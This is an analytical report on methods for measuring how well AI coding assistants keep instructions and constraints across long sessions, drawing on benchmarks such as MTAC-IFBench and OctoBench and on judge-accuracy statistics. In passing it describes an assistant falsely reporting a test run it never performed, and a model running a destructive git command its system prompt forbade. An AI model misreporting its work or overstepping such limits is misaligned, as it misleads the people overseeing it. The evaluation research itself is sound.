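MTAC-IFBench is the most direct test so far, because it scores compliance with constraints after every turn of a long programming session. Wen and colleagues started from single requests for software, some written by human experts and some taken from existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro expanded each request into two sequences of 5 to 10 messages, giving 374 sequences in total. The first message in each sequence asks for a basic skeleton of the project, and later ones add or change features.

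A second model, Seed-2.0-Pro, added the constraints. It wrote up to eight into a context file and then up to two into each user message. Each constraint in a message was either new or a replacement for one from an earlier message, while those in the context file never changed. The model worked from 190 examples the researchers had collected, plus reworded versions of them. It checked each result for clarity, consistency, completeness and feasibility, and the researchers discarded any sequence that failed five times at the same step.

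Seventeen students and graduates then inspected the sequences. They threw out any with unclear, contradictory or impossible instructions and corrected the checklists of the rest, for example by deleting rules that a later turn had replaced. The final benchmark has 100 sessions, averaging 7.04 turns and 91.33 constraints each.

The second figure counts a rule again for each turn it stays in force, so a rule that lasts seven turns gets seven verdicts and counts as seven constraints. A seven-turn session can have at most 22 different rules, because the context file has at most eight and each message at most two, assuming each rule appears as one item on the checklist. In a typical turn, the assistant has about 13 rules to follow.

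Seed-2.0-Pro had instructions to choose rules that an assistant would probably break if nobody had asked for them. An assistant is therefore less likely to keep a rule by coincidence, the problem that Huang and colleagues raised. But this also produces some odd rules, such as requiring every code file to contain exactly four comment lines or every reply to end with "meow~". Few projects have rules like these, so the results are a better guide to how well assistants keep track of arbitrary instructions than to how they would handle an ordinary context file.

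### What happened over ten turns

Wen and colleagues ran eleven models in Claude Code. Scripts and judges gave the verdicts, which matched those of human reviewers on about 92% of the constraints in a sample. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Rate | Turns 1–2 | Turns 3–4 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 7–8 | Turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Constraint rate | 85.8 | 80.8 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 76.1 |
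| | All-constraints rate | 27.6 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constraint rate | 82.4 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| | All-constraints rate | 19.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Constraint rate | 81.6 | 74.9 | 67.7 | 61.7 | 58.2 |
| | All-constraints rate | 28.1 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Constraint rate | 72.4 | 67.8 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 49.7 |
| | All-constraints rate | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

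GLM-5.2 had the best averages on both rates. Its constraint rate fell by about ten points, mostly before turn five. Opus 4.6 hardly declined after turn five. Gemini 3.1 Pro began within a point of Opus 4.6 and ended 18 points behind. In a test of one or two turns, these two models would have scored about the same.

The all-constraints rate fell much faster, partly because rules accumulate during a session. A rule stays in force unless a later message replaces it, so the list can grow from at most ten rules in turn one to as many as 22 in turn seven. A turn with more rules is more likely to fail, even if the assistant keeps each rule as reliably as before. Wen and colleagues report the average number of constraints per turn, but not separately for early and late turns, so readers can't work out how much of the fall from 27.6% to 2.6% comes from the longer lists.

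A longer list doesn't lower the constraint rate in the same automatic way, but the mix of rules changes over a session. Later turns contain a larger share of rules from user messages, which are harder for assistants to keep following. Sessions also vary in length from five to ten turns, so only the longest contribute to the last column, and those may involve more difficult projects.

Tracking compliance with the context-file rules avoids part of this problem because those rules stay the same throughout a session. Averaged over all the models, compliance with them declined much less than compliance with rules from user messages. Wen and colleagues recommend putting important rules in the context file. They also tested the effect of placement more directly in 30 of the sessions by moving the context-file rules into either the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions to the model)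 or the first user message. Assistants typically followed the rules best when they were in the context file. This test is better evidence about placement because the rules are the same in each version, but the reported scores are averages over all turns, so they don't show whether placement changes the rate of decline.

Assistants followed a rule less often when it replaced an earlier one than when it was newly added. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old rule interferes with the new one. Another possible reason is that a replacement often requires more work. If the user changes a naming rule in turn five, the assistant may have to rename everything it wrote in the first four turns. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving some assistants a workspace that already complies with the new rule. EvoCode-Bench shows a similar pattern in whether the code works. Assistants passed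 43.2% of early turns that only extended the software, 31.9% of those that corrected an earlier requirement and 25.0% of those that conflicted with one.

The harness affected how much compliance fell during a session as well as how high it was. Eight of the models also ran in OpenCode, where GLM-5.2 started lower, at 80.6%, but lost only 6.4 points by the last turns. Wen and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to how OpenCode handles old context, but they didn't test this by changing the context handling alone.

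### Decline within a single turn

McMillan's experiment had no later turns, but compliance still fell as the assistant wrote more code. Its main purpose was to test common advice about context files. The one rule he scored required the comment "// @tracked" as the first line inside every function the assistant added or changed, which a script could check exactly. Without the rule, no assistant wrote the comment in any of 1,669 functions, so every compliant function was a response to the instruction.

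He ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript codebases, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and checked 16,050 functions. There were 50 sessions in each condition, divided equally among five programming tasks on the main codebase. He varied four features of the context files:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
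| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom of a 250-line file | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with two further files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Conflicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For file size and conflict, a further analysis found evidence of no effect within the range tested. For position and number of files, the experiment could rule out differences larger than about 6 points but not smaller ones. Many real context files fall within the tested sizes, but McMillan notes that some repositories have context files of 5,000 lines. The results don't extend to policy documents like those in *HANDBOOK.md*.

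Compliance depended far more on the task than on the context file. Assistants added the comment to 71.3% of functions when they built a new analytics page but to only 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar, though both tasks involved about the same number of functions. Compliance also differed between models and codebases. With the same context file, Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%, and Sonnet's rate was 11 percentage points lower on the second codebase.

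McMillan found the largest effect by comparing functions in the order the assistant wrote them. On average, the odds that a function carried the comment were 5.6% lower than for the function before it. Odds here are the chance of including the comment divided by the chance of omitting it. If the effect were constant, an assistant with a 75% chance of including the comment in its first function would have about a 57% chance in its fifteenth.

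The decline varied by task, however. It was steep for the analytics page and moderate for the sidebar, and a third task, adding a login system, showed no overall decline. It also varied by type of file. On the analytics task, the share of compliant functions in component files (reusable parts of a page) fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on, while the share in page and layout files stayed high. McMillan hadn't planned to study order and says the finding needs independent replication.

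Assistants often followed the rule again after breaking it. In sessions with at least one omitted comment, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, but across those sessions 55.0% of the functions after it still had the comment. An evaluator who gives one verdict per session would record all of these sessions as the same failure. Counting user messages would also mislead, because one request that produces 20 functions gives the assistant more chances to break a rule than five requests that each change one line.

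### Four things that grow with a session

A longer session usually has more text, more rules, more code and more of the assistant's own earlier mistakes. Any of these could lower compliance, and each would need a different fix.

More text may make a rule harder for the model to use. The cause could be the total amount of text or the distance between the rule and the point where it applies. McMillan's test of position moved the rule within a 250-line file, a small distance compared with four turns of commands and test output.

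Adding rules can divide the assistant's attention or introduce conflicts that nobody notices. It also lowers the all-constraints rate, even if the assistant follows each rule as often as before.

A larger codebase gives an assistant more opportunities to break a rule. Many constraints in MTAC-IFBench apply to every file the assistant creates, but each constraint gets a single verdict per turn. If an assistant had a 98% chance of complying in each file, independently of the others, it would keep such a rule throughout a 10-file project 82% of the time, but throughout a 30-file project only 55% of the time. Its score would fall as the project grew, even though its reliability per file hadn't changed.

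Earlier mistakes can persist in two ways. If a file breaks a project-wide rule in turn two, a check of the whole project will report the same breach every turn until the file is fixed. The assistant may also copy its own earlier breaches from the session record, such as committing without running the tests.

The existing comparisons each change several of these at once:

| Comparison | Text | Rules or requirements | Codebase | Earlier work | Scored |
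|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: early and late turns | Grows | Grow | Grows | The assistant's own | Constraints |
| McMillan: short and long context files | Grows | Same scored rule | Same | None | One constraint |
| McMillan: early and late functions | Grows | Same | Grows | The assistant's own | One constraint |
| Shen and colleagues: own code and reference code | Differs | Same | Differs | Own or reference | Working code |
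| Sobal and colleagues: successive turns | Grows | Grow | Grows, to about 6,000 lines | The assistant's own | Working code |
| Raghavendra and colleagues: one turn and many | Grows | Same by the end | Same at the start | Own, in the long version | Working code |

McMillan's comparison of file sizes comes closest to changing only one factor, and it found no effect. The comparisons that found a decline don't show what caused it. In SWE-INTERACT, for instance, the assistant receives the same requirements in both versions, so the number of requirements can't explain the lower success rate in the long version. But the long version also starts with a vague request, and the assistant has to revise code it wrote before the user had made the requirements clear.

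### Changing one at a time

An evaluator could separate the causes by recording the first part of a session and changing one thing in the recording. For example, the assistant might have kept every rule through turn four of a refund session. Each new run would start with a copy of that conversation and workspace, and the assistant would then receive the turn-five request to fix the missing cent. The evaluator would score the same four rules every time: folder, dependency, reproduction and test.

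| Version | Change to the recording | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | |
| More text | Long, irrelevant test logs in turn two | Rules, code and earlier conduct |
| More rules | Twenty further rules in the context file, in place of descriptive text of equal length | Amount of text, code and earlier conduct |
| Larger codebase | Several unrelated services in the repository | Conversation, rules and earlier conduct |
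| Earlier mistake | A commit in turn three without a test run, with a harmless command in place of the run | Amount of text, rules and code |

The extra rules have to be compatible with the original ones, and the evaluator shouldn't include them in the score. Otherwise the version with more rules would have a lower all-constraints rate simply because it has more ways to fail. Placing the logs before the rule in one variant and after it in another would show whether the total amount of text matters or only the distance from the rule.

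The versions won't separate the causes perfectly. In a larger repository, the assistant will probably read more files during turn five, which adds text. The evaluator can record how much text is added and compare the result with the version that adds only text. The last version tests a mistake in the conversation without changing the code. A mistake in the code, such as a refund function outside the permitted folder, needs its own version because it changes what the assistant has to do in turn five.

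For an 80% chance of telling a compliance rate of 80% from one of 65%, the evaluator would need about 140 runs of each version, or 700 in all. McMillan had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point difference with 50 sessions per condition, but each of his sessions produced about ten verdicts on the same rule, while the reproduction rule gets only one verdict per run, in turn five. Only the fifth turn has to run live, so the experiment would cost much less than 700 complete sessions. The evaluator should make a separate recording for each combination of model and harness, since an assistant may treat another assistant's history differently from its own.

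## Deciding whether each constraint was kept

The experiment on the refund session would need 2,800 verdicts, one for each of four rules in 700 runs. A person could read a few dozen of the trajectories, but checks or judges would have to decide the rest. Neither can find a breach that the evidence doesn't show, so the evaluator should decide what evidence each rule needs before choosing how to examine it.

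### Matching each rule to its evidence

If the assistant wrote the whole project, the evaluator can check a rule about the code itself, such as a naming convention, from the final files alone. In an existing repository, the evaluator also needs the *diff*, the list of lines the assistant added, changed or removed. Without it, the evaluator may blame the assistant for code somebody else wrote. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) generated checks for twelve open-source Python projects and ran them on the existing code, where they reported 5,435 potential violations.

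Checking whether the assistant kept a rule about its conduct requires the command log, and often the order of events. Checking a rule about its report requires both the report and the log.

| Rule | Evidence | What the final files alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Diff after each turn, and edits in the log | An edit outside the folder that the assistant later undid |
| Dependency | Package list after each turn | A forbidden package added in turn two and removed in turn three |
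| Reproduction | Order of test runs and edits in turn five | A test that the assistant first ran after the fix |
| Test | Test runs, edits and commits, in order | A commit without a test run |
| Reporting | Final message compared with the log | A run that the message lists but that never happened |

Fuller evidence can reveal cases that the rule doesn't clearly cover. Suppose the assistant edits a shared file outside the allowed folder, notices the mistake and restores the file. The merge request won't show the edit, so a developer who cares only about the merge request would say the assistant kept the rule, even though it did edit outside the folder. This is another borderline case to settle before the first run.

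### A check for the test rule

A script can decide the test rule from the log. This one goes through the session and keeps track of whether the assistant has tested the current version of the code:

```
check_test_rule(events):
    tested = false
    commits = 0
    for each event, in order:
        if the event edits the code:
            tested = false
        if the event runs the whole test suite:
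            tested = true
        if the event is a commit:
            commits = commits + 1
            if not tested:
                return BROKEN
    if commits == 0:
        return NOT_APPLICABLE
    return KEPT
```

The check returns KEPT for both trajectories in the running example and NOT_APPLICABLE for a session without a commit. If it only looked for untested commits, it would find none in that session and return KEPT, which would be a vacuous pass.

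Even writing this short script requires interpreting the rule. A failing test run counts, because the rule requires only that the assistant run the tests. Two commits in a row need only one test run if the assistant edited nothing between them. If it changed even one line after the tests, the next commit breaks the rule.

Recognizing the events is harder than writing the logic. An assistant might run the tests with `pytest`, `make test`, or a script that calls one of these. A check that accepts only the command in the developer's example would wrongly report a breach for the other two. This was the most common fault that Voria and colleagues found in scripts for real commits. A check that monitors only the harness's editing tool will also miss edits made through a shell command. A command such as `pytest; git commit` puts a test run and a commit into one log entry, which the check has to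 split. Each of these cases makes a good fixture, because the event list takes only a minute to write.

### Compiling a context file into checks

Sharma's ContextCov writes such checks automatically. It parses the context file as a tree of headings, so each instruction keeps the headings above it. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" then applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each instruction as a statement that makes sense on its own and assigns it to one of four kinds. Claude Code then writes the check, tries it on samples and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. Before accepting the check, ContextCov validates its syntax and does a trial run.

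The examples in the table come from the context file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The counts come from the evaluation on the twelve Python projects.

| Kind of rule | How ContextCov checks it | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A wrapper intercepts a command and inspects it before it runs | Never use `npm run compile` | 296 |
| Source | A parser turns each file into a syntax tree, which the check searches for forbidden patterns | Prefer `async/await` to `then` calls | 241 |
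| Architecture, by script | The check examines where files are and which modules import which | Put files only in certain subfolders of `workbench` | 158 |
| Architecture, by judge | A language model reads the change and may issue a warning | Don't use another component's storage keys | 93 |

The `workbench` example shows how a compiled check can be stricter than the text it came from. VS Code's file lists the subfolders and describes what each is for. ContextCov's rule forbids any others, although the excerpt of the file that Sharma prints doesn't.

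Sharma also interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, the rule "Use pnpm" (a package manager) blocks three rival package managers everywhere in the repository, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can override a false alarm, whereas a missed breach may go unnoticed. This is reasonable for a tool that protects a repository, but in an evaluation every false alarm lowers the assistant's score.

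Human reviewers examined 384 of the 5,435 reported violations and confirmed 82.81% of them, so about one in six was a false alarm. They reviewed only reported violations, so their review doesn't measure how many the checks missed. The context files were unusual because a language model had written them from each project's existing documentation and settings.

Sharma then tested whether feedback from the checks helps an assistant comply. GPT-5.2 worked on 300 tasks in OpenCode. With feedback from ContextCov, 88.3% of its final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% with only the context file. Because the same checks supplied both the feedback and the score, the improvement shows that the assistant could satisfy the checks, including any that misread the rule. It is weaker evidence that the assistant kept the rules.

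In a third condition, a reviewing language model gave the feedback, and Sharma reports that ContextCov's checks found no violations in 50.3% of patches. But Sharma gives the same count, 151 of 300, for patches in which the reviewing model found no violations. It is unclear which measure the 50.3% comes from, so the comparison with ContextCov is hard to interpret.

An evaluator who uses ContextCov for measurement should change its wrappers to record forbidden commands and let them run, because blocking them would give the assistant feedback during the session. The wrappers intercept commands by program name, so they miss commands that call a program by its full path.

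### What judges can add, and what misleads them

Some rules need more interpretation than a script can provide. For the reproduction rule, a script can confirm that a test failed before the first edit in turn five, but it can't easily determine whether the missing cent or a typo in the test caused the failure. A judge can read the test and its output to assess the cause.

The assistant's own account can mislead a judge. In trajectory B, for example, the judge might accept the assistant's claim to have reproduced the bug instead of searching a long log for the run. To guard against this, the evaluator can withhold the assistant's messages when the judge checks rules about conduct. The judge still needs the message to check the reporting rule, because that rule is about the message itself. Requiring the judge to cite a log entry for each verdict on conduct also helps.

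A judge can also miss a breach if it gives the model credit for taking precautions first. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, the system prompt forbade `git reset --hard`, a command that can destroy unsaved work, but the user asked for it. The model ChatGLM-4.6 checked the state of the repository, suggested backups and then ran the forbidden command.

Judges with tools can search the whole trajectory, build the project or open its pages in a browser. In MTAC-IFBench, Wen and colleagues give such a judge the trajectory, the assistant's last reply and the project folder. Their scripts receive only the reply and the folder, so they can't check rules about the order of steps. But tools can also introduce errors. If the judge runs the test suite and it passes, that shows the code works now, but not whether the assistant ran the tests before committing. The judge may also change files as it investigates,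 so it should work on a copy.

| Method | Suits | Typical errors | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Paths, package lists, exact commands | Requiring one example of many valid forms; vacuous passes | Fixtures with variant commands and with no opportunity |
| Judge without tools | Meaning of messages and short logs | Trusting the assistant's summary; favoring its own model family | Log entries as proof; comparison with human verdicts |
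| Judge with tools | Rules that require searching or running the project | The same errors, and mistaking its own test run for the assistant's | A copy of the project; separate logs for judge and assistant |

Judges can also produce vacuous passes, where a rule counts as kept only because it never applied in that turn. Wen and colleagues allow only two verdicts, so such a rule has to count as kept or broken. Ding and colleagues exclude these items from the score.

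### OctoBench

Ding and colleagues use judges for every verdict in OctoBench. The benchmark has 34 environments, each a packaged repository with the software and instructions a task needs. Annotators wrote 72 tasks, and a language model expanded these to 217. The tasks have 7,098 checklist items in total, about 33 each. The rules come from system prompts, user messages, context files, memory files, tool definitions, reminders that the harness inserts, and *skills*, which are sets of instructions for a particular kind of work.

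Users never see some of these rules, so the visible conversation would be incomplete evidence. Ding and colleagues placed a proxy between the harness and the model to store every request and response. Each request contains the conversation as the model received it, including the hidden reminders. A program merges the requests into one trajectory, removes duplicates and shortens very long outputs. The raw requests also show whether compaction had removed a rule before the assistant broke it.

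To write the checklists, Ding and colleagues had an assistant based on GPT-5.1 attempt each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then proposed yes-or-no items from each trajectory and merged them into one list. People reviewed the lists with a model's help, and a separate human audit found over 95% of sampled items clear, decidable and based on explicit evidence. About 79% of the items cover formats, styles and policies. Most of the others concern whether the assistant did the task itself, such as implementing the requested code, so OctoBench's constraint rate partly measures task completion.

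Three judges scored every trajectory from the eight models tested. Each cell gives the constraint rate and then the all-constraints rate, in percent, averaged over the judges.

| Model | Overall | Claude Code | Kilo | Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 / 28.1 | 84.4 / 28.4 | 89.3 / 20.0 | 94.6 / 40.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9 / 18.2 | 82.8 / 18.6 | 87.0 / 16.5 | 92.4 / 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 / 14.7 | 80.9 / 14.8 | 84.6 / 15.2 | 89.7 / 12.0 |
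| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1 / 14.7 | 80.9 / 16.7 | 80.9 / 4.4 | 84.7 / 7.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1 / 13.0 | 79.6 / 14.4 | 79.9 / 5.0 | 87.0 / 8.7 |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 80.4 / 12.7 | 80.1 / 13.9 | 80.2 / 7.0 | 84.7 / 7.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3 / 9.8 | 79.9 / 11.0 | 81.5 / 4.5 | 84.2 / 3.4 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 79.8 / 9.7 | 79.2 / 10.8 | 80.8 / 3.7 | 85.4 / 5.2 |

Every model had a higher constraint rate in Droid than in Claude Code, but all except Opus 4.5 had a lower all-constraints rate in Droid. Ding and colleagues conclude that compliance varies with the harness for many models. The table is weak evidence for this, because the harnesses didn't run the same tasks. The overall figures are so close to the Claude Code figures that Claude Code must account for roughly four-fifths of the results, and Droid for less than a tenth. Only the Claude Code tasks tested skills, which assistants followed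 relatively poorly. Comparing harnesses requires giving each one the same tasks.

The all-constraints rate also tended to fall as the assistant took more steps, except with Opus 4.5. This may be partly because difficult tasks take more steps and a longer trajectory can trigger more of the conditional rules.

In 32 further tasks, two sources contradicted each other on one point. All eight models usually followed the user or the system prompt over the context file. When the user contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the user in 40% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. A judge can decide such cases only if the checklist records which source takes priority.

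### Whether judges favor their own family

A judge may score models from the company that made it too generously. OctoBench's judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the last two were also among the models tested. Ding and colleagues found no such bias. No model's rank differed by more than one place between judges, and neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Gemini 3 Pro ranked itself higher than the other judges ranked it.

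Comparing ranks can miss a small bias, however. Opus 4.5 led by about ten points, so a few points of favoritism wouldn't have changed its rank. Sonnet 4.5 gave Opus an all-constraints rate of 31.3%, compared with 27.2% from GPT-5.1 and 25.9% from Gemini. It gave every other model a lower rate than GPT-5.1 did. But of the three judges, Sonnet gave its own work the lowest all-constraints rate and also gave Opus the lowest constraint rate. These results don't show a consistent bias in either direction.

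Similarly, two of the eleven models tested in MTAC-IFBench were also used in grading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged constraints, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the verification scripts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that judges may favor their own work, but they don't report the judges' accuracy separately for each model. *Harness-IF* also relies on a judge, so the same bias could affect it. Comparing the judge with human reviewers on trajectories from its own model family and from others would test for this bias directly.

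### Why high agreement can hide missed breaches

To validate their verdicts, Wen and colleagues randomly sampled 400 constraint items. Two people judged each item independently, a third cross-checked, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

| Method | Items | Agreement with people | F1, kept | F1, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 164 | 0.921 | 0.939 | 0.887 |
| Judges with tools | 236 | 0.924 | 0.949 | 0.845 |

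Agreement is the share of items on which the method's verdict matched the human one. *F1* on broken constraints combines the share of "broken" verdicts that were right with the share of real breaches that the method caught. Scripts and judges have almost the same agreement, but that doesn't mean they are equally good, because scripts checked the clear-cut items and judges checked the more complex ones.

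Agreement looks high partly because most constraints were kept. The published figures imply that the judges and the people agreed on 169 kept items and 49 broken ones, and disagreed on 18. A judge that always answered "kept" would therefore have agreed with the people on 72–79% of the items without catching any broken constraints. F1 on broken constraints is lower than agreement because it leaves out the 169 items that both marked as kept, so the 18 disagreements have a larger effect.

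Even F1 doesn't show how many of the judges' errors were missed breaches and how many were false alarms. The published figures are consistent with all 18 disagreements being missed breaches, in which case the judges caught only 73% of breaches, but also with all 18 being false alarms, in which case they caught every breach.

Sharma's results show the same problem with the verdicts reversed. A judge agreed with the human reviewers on 85.42% of the 384 reported violations. Since the reviewers had confirmed 82.81% of them, a judge that confirmed every reported violation would have agreed with them almost as often.

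*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. It is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance, given how often each uses each verdict, and 1 when they always agree. Sharma's judge had a kappa of 0.61. Together with the other figures, this implies that nearly all the judge's errors were real violations it dismissed.

OctoBench's judge agreed with two human experts on an average of 81.5% of about 200 items, compared with 92.4% agreement in MTAC-IFBench. These percentages aren't directly comparable because Ding and colleagues chose equal numbers of OctoBench items that the judge had passed and failed, so guessing would have produced 50% agreement. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are closer, at 0.63 for OctoBench and about 0.8 for MTAC-IFBench (calculated from its published figures). OctoBench's two experts agreed with each other on 91.0% of items, with a kappa of 0.81.

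### Correcting a constraint rate for judge error

An evaluator can correct for a judge's mistakes after measuring how it does on kept and broken constraints separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of kept constraints that the judge calls kept. *Specificity* is the share of broken constraints that it calls broken. (Some papers treat "broken" as the positive verdict, which swaps the two terms.)

The judge's "kept" verdicts come from two places: kept constraints that it recognized, and broken ones that it missed. The observed constraint rate is therefore

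observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with the true rate gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.75 marks 80% of an assistant's constraints as kept, the true rate is (0.80 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.72, or about 76%. Out of 1,000 constraints, the assistant kept about 764. The judge correctly marks 741 of those as kept and wrongly marks 59 of the 236 broken ones as kept, which makes 800. It would agree with people on about 92% of the items even though it misses a quarter of all breaches.

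The correction can also raise a score. With the same judge, an assistant that actually kept 95% of its constraints would appear to keep about 93%, because false alarms on kept constraints would outnumber missed breaches. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 89%. The judge's errors therefore make the differences between assistants look smaller than they are.

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows both error rates accurately. Specificity is usually harder to estimate because broken constraints are scarcer than kept ones. If the specificity of 0.75 came from the judge catching 45 of 60 broken constraints, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.84. The corrected constraint rate could then be anywhere from about 72% to 79%, even if the other two figures were exact. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the judge is hardly better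 than guessing, and the correction becomes too unstable to use.

A random sample may contain too few breaches for a good estimate. The evaluator can plant breaches in fixtures, although these may be easier to spot than natural ones. The evaluator can also sample equally from the judge's "kept" and "broken" verdicts, as Ding and colleagues do. This measures how often each verdict is right, rather than sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator can still estimate the true rate by taking the proportion of constraints actually kept in each group and weighting it by that group's share of all verdicts. If 92.6% of the "kept" verdicts in the example were right and 11.5% of the "broken" verdicts were wrong, the true rate would be 0.80 × 0.926 + 0.20 × 0.115, again about 76%.

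The judge's error rates can differ between assistants, so one correction may not suit all of them. Suppose two assistants both score 80%, but the judge detects 75% of the first assistant's breaches and only 60% of the second's, because the second belongs to the judge's own model family. The true rate of keeping constraints is then about 76% for the first assistant and 70% for the second.

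## Turning verdicts into a score

Once every constraint has a verdict, the evaluator must decide what to count. With one verdict per constraint, trajectory B in the refund example kept three of five, or 60%. Scoring the same trajectory turn by turn gives a much higher result. Suppose the assistant edits code and commits in each of the first five turns. The folder, dependency and test rules then each get five verdicts, the reproduction rule gets one in turn five, and the reporting rule gets one in turn six. B passes 15 of these 17 checks, or 88%.

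### Formulas for the two rates

constraint rate = kept verdicts / (kept verdicts + broken verdicts)

all-constraints rate = turns with no broken constraint / turns with at least one applicable constraint

The second formula also works with sessions or tasks instead of turns. B has four clean turns out of six (67%) but no clean session (0%), so a published rate means little unless the evaluator states the unit.

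Neither formula includes "not applicable" verdicts. Wen and colleagues calculate the all-constraints rate by multiplying the verdicts in each turn, with 1 for kept and 0 for broken, so a single breach makes the product zero. The product of no numbers is 1 by convention, so a program that uses this method would count a turn without applicable constraints as clean, which is a vacuous pass for the whole turn.

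The score also depends on the order of averaging. Huang and colleagues pool all the verdicts and divide once, which gives every verdict the same weight. Wen and colleagues calculate a rate for each turn and then average the rates, which gives every turn the same weight. B scores 88% by the pooled method and 79% by the per-turn method, which averages 100% in turns one to four, 75% in turn five and 0% in turn six. Either method is defensible, but a pooled rate from one paper isn't comparable with an averaged rate from another.

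### Why neither rate predicts the other

In MTAC-IFBench, GLM-5.2 kept 80.4% of constraints, with about 13 per turn. If each constraint independently had an 80.4% chance of being kept, about 6% of turns would be clean (0.804^13). GLM-5.2 had 12.7% clean turns, more than twice as many.

One reason is that turns differ in difficulty. Suppose an assistant has a 95% chance of keeping each constraint in half of its turns and a 65.8% chance in the other half. The average is still 80.4%, but about 51% of the easy turns and almost none of the hard ones would meet every constraint. The easy turns would therefore raise the all-constraints rate to 26%, far higher than the average suggests.

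Early turns in MTAC-IFBench have fewer constraints than later ones, and GLM-5.2 kept a larger share of them. Wen and colleagues publish the constraint rate for each stage of the session but not the number of constraints. The table therefore assumes that the context file supplies seven rules and each message adds 1.4 on average, which matches the overall average of 13. Both predictions treat the constraints within a turn as independent.

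| Turns | Clean turns predicted with 13 rules throughout | Assumed number of rules | Clean turns predicted with a growing list | Clean turns observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.7% | 9.1 | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| 3–4 | 6.3% | 11.9 | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| 5–6 | 3.9% | 14.7 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 7–8 | 4.0% | 17.5 | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| 9–10 | 2.9% | 20.3 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| All | 7.3% | 13 | 10.1% | 12.7% |

Allowing for the lower constraint rate in later turns raises the prediction from 6% to about 7%, and allowing for the growing list raises it to about 10%. If the assumption is roughly right, differences between turns explain more than half the gap.

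Much of the rest probably comes from clustered failures. When breaches occur together, the same number of breaches spoils fewer turns. In Trajectory B, for example, the assistant skipped a test run and then falsely reported it in its final message. If it had reproduced the bug, it would have had no reason to invent that entry. Differences between sessions would have a similar effect, because an easy project can produce several clean turns in a row. The rows for turns 7–8 and 9–10 fit this explanation, but they probably represent only about five clean turns and one clean turn respectively.

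For a given constraint rate, differences between rules in the same turn lower the share of clean turns. If an assistant almost always keeps twelve rules but keeps the thirteenth only 20% of the time, at most 20% of its turns can be clean, although its constraint rate is about 94%. In principle, a constraint rate of 80.4% with 13 constraints per turn is compatible with any all-constraints rate from 0% to 80.4%, so an evaluator has to measure both rates.

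Because breaches cluster, a scorer must also decide whether to count every one. Huang and colleagues noticed that one missing file could make an assistant fail many rules about that file, so they keep the most serious failure and mark the dependent ones as having had no opportunity. This raises the constraint rate and leaves the all-constraints rate unchanged. The adjustment is fair only if the first breach made the others unavoidable. In trajectory B, the assistant could still have reported that it had not reproduced the bug, so both breaches should count.

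### Running the same session several times

A model's output varies by chance, so an assistant may keep every constraint in one run and break several in the next. Even so, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that papers too often base a score on a single run. Huang and colleagues ran each item three times with each model. On average, a model's best and worst rounds on the same item differed by 15.6 percentage points, more than the 13.7 points between the best and worst models overall.

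By running the same task several times, an evaluator can estimate *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or *pass^k*, the chance that all of them do. Pass@k is useful when a developer can generate several solutions and pick the best one. Pass^k is usually the better measure for constraints, because complying in one run doesn't undo a breach in another.

If c of n runs were clean, the usual estimate is

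pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices in which every run was clean. With eight clean runs out of ten and k = 3, there are 56 all-clean choices out of 120, so the estimate is 47%.

The estimate becomes very unstable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials and so has a pass^8 of 2.2%, which it interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. If the agent's true success rate were 80% and the trials were independent, the chance would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. An evaluator who wants to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row needs many more than ten trials.

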